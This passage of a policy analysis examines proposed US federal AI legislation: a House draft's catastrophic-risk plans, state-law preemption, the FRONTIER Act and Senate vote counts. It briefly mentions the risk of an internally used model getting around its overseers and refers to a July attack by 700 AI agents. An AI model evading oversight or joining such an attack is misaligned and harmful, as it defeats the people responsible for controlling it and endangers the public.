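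These companies would have to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have to explain how a company protects its unreleased weights and responds to serious incidents. The draft's duties extend to models that a company uses only internally, and cover the risk that such a model might get around its overseers. The Senate testing bill's ban on deployment does not extend to internal use. Companies that break the draft's rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, which is the minimum penalty in the testing bill.

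A revenue threshold protects small firms better than a compute threshold does, and it needs less updating when training becomes cheaper. But it would not cover a company that raised billions of dollars and trained a powerful model before selling anything.

In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI, so the preemption was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. But Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would have enforced the federal standards instead. The draft would also have preempted California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

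Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little in exchange for the states' powers. Their objection is strongest for dangers not yet noticed, since a state could not respond to a new problem in AI development until the three-year preemption ended. The draft's supporters could reply that the preemption is temporary and that a national audit requirement is worth more than a few state disclosure laws.

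In July the House sponsors introduced a separate FRONTIER Act, drawn from the larger draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, had helped release the June draft. After the Hugging Face attack, he pushed for a markup in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Speaker Johnson had no interest in moving AI legislation before the election.

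The election strengthened Trahan's position. In November her deputy chief of staff told Reuters that she would push for independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying that companies can be responsible when AI systems cause harm. A version that let stronger state laws stand would answer Carson's objection and suit most Democrats. But Republicans such as Cruz most want a federal bill to override those laws, so this version could pass the House more easily and still fail in the Senate.

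### Combined or side by side

Van Hollen's plan includes both safety and antitrust proposals, but they work independently. The Senate could pass independent testing without the self-preferencing bill, or the reverse, and the measure it passed would work the same way. Hickenlooper's letter connects the two even less, because it still treats competition policy as a subject for study. The Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill would have the government measure harm to competition, among other harms, but offers no remedy for it.

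The proposals for a narrow antitrust exemption come closer, because they would change competition law to allow a particular kind of safety work. One provision of the Great American AI Act draft also comes closer, by extending the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal 2035. Both would put safety cooperation ahead of antitrust enforcement, and an antimonopolist would want something in return, such as a right for small developers to receive the same warnings as large ones.

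The House draft's revenue threshold also serves both aims, since it puts the cost of safety rules on companies that can pay. A plan that combined the aims more fully would require the largest developers to give independent evaluators access, and bar those developers from using the resulting standards to exclude competitors. None of the leadership plans includes both requirements.

### Are Republican votes still needed?

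Unless Democrats change the filibuster, an antitrust bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republicans even if none of their own members defected. They should not count on that, since some were reluctant to support an antitrust bill in 2022. If three Democrats opposed the bill, its sponsors would need seven Republicans.

The partners would vary with the bill. Hawley is an obvious partner on testing and liability. Grassley sponsors the self-preferencing bill, Kennedy wants a shutdown switch, and Banks has supported sharing threat information. There is no evidence that all four would vote for one package, so a combined bill could lose votes that separate bills would win. This is a practical reason for Van Hollen to keep the safety and antitrust bills apart, even if a combined law would be better.

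Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, so that opponents could block the rules only by risking the rest of the bill. But even 60 votes would not overcome a veto, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules. If every senator voted, an override would take 67 Senate votes, or all 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could produce enough support and that legislation was much more likely than people expected. The attack by 700 agents in July did not produce enough support, so he may have meant a more serious crisis.
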